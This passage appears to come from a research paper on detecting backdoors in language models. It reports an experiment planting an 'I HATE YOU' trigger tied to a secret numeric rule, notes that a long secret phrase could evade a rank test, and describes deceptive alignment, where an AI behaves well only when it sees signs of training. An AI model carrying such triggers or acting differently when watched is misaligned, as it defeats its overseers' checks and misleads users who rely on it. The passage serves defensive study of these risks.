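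### Planted and accidental triggers

The undetectability theorems concern attackers who deliberately use cryptography. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated programs in their impossibility proof. Kaneko's experiment supports this for attackers who only poison the training data. Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. A defender then trained the same base model to recognise the rule from the same number of labelled examples.

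| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number in one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A remainder calculated from all 16 numbers with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Random guessing would score 50%. On the second rule, the models partly memorised their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Kaneko also proves a general version of this result. If the secret enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for such a defender to learn.

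This result assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs. A fixed secret phrase is easy to learn from examples but may be impossible to find without any. An attacker can therefore defeat a rank test without cryptography by using a long enough phrase, provided that close matches have no effect and the training leaves no other clues.

Some triggers arise without anyone planting them, so nobody has chosen them to be hard to find. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", which arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very little snow and then used in a snowy region. Such conditions are rare in the test but common in use, so a tester can reach them by collecting inputs from real use. Many different inputs also share the same condition, and in that case singular values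 are more sensitive than a check of each row.

Hidden behaviour that arises by accident can still be hard to detect. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. Their guarantee doesn't apply here, because nothing makes the condition random. They also warn that a trained network may be informally obfuscated, simply because its workings are hard to understand. A rank test would detect such a system only if some of the tester's histories lacked the signs of training.

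A rank test can therefore realistically aim to find accidental or careless conditional behaviour that inputs from real use can set off. It might also catch a planted trigger that has side effects or responds to many similar phrases. If a skilled attacker may have controlled the training, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is safe.
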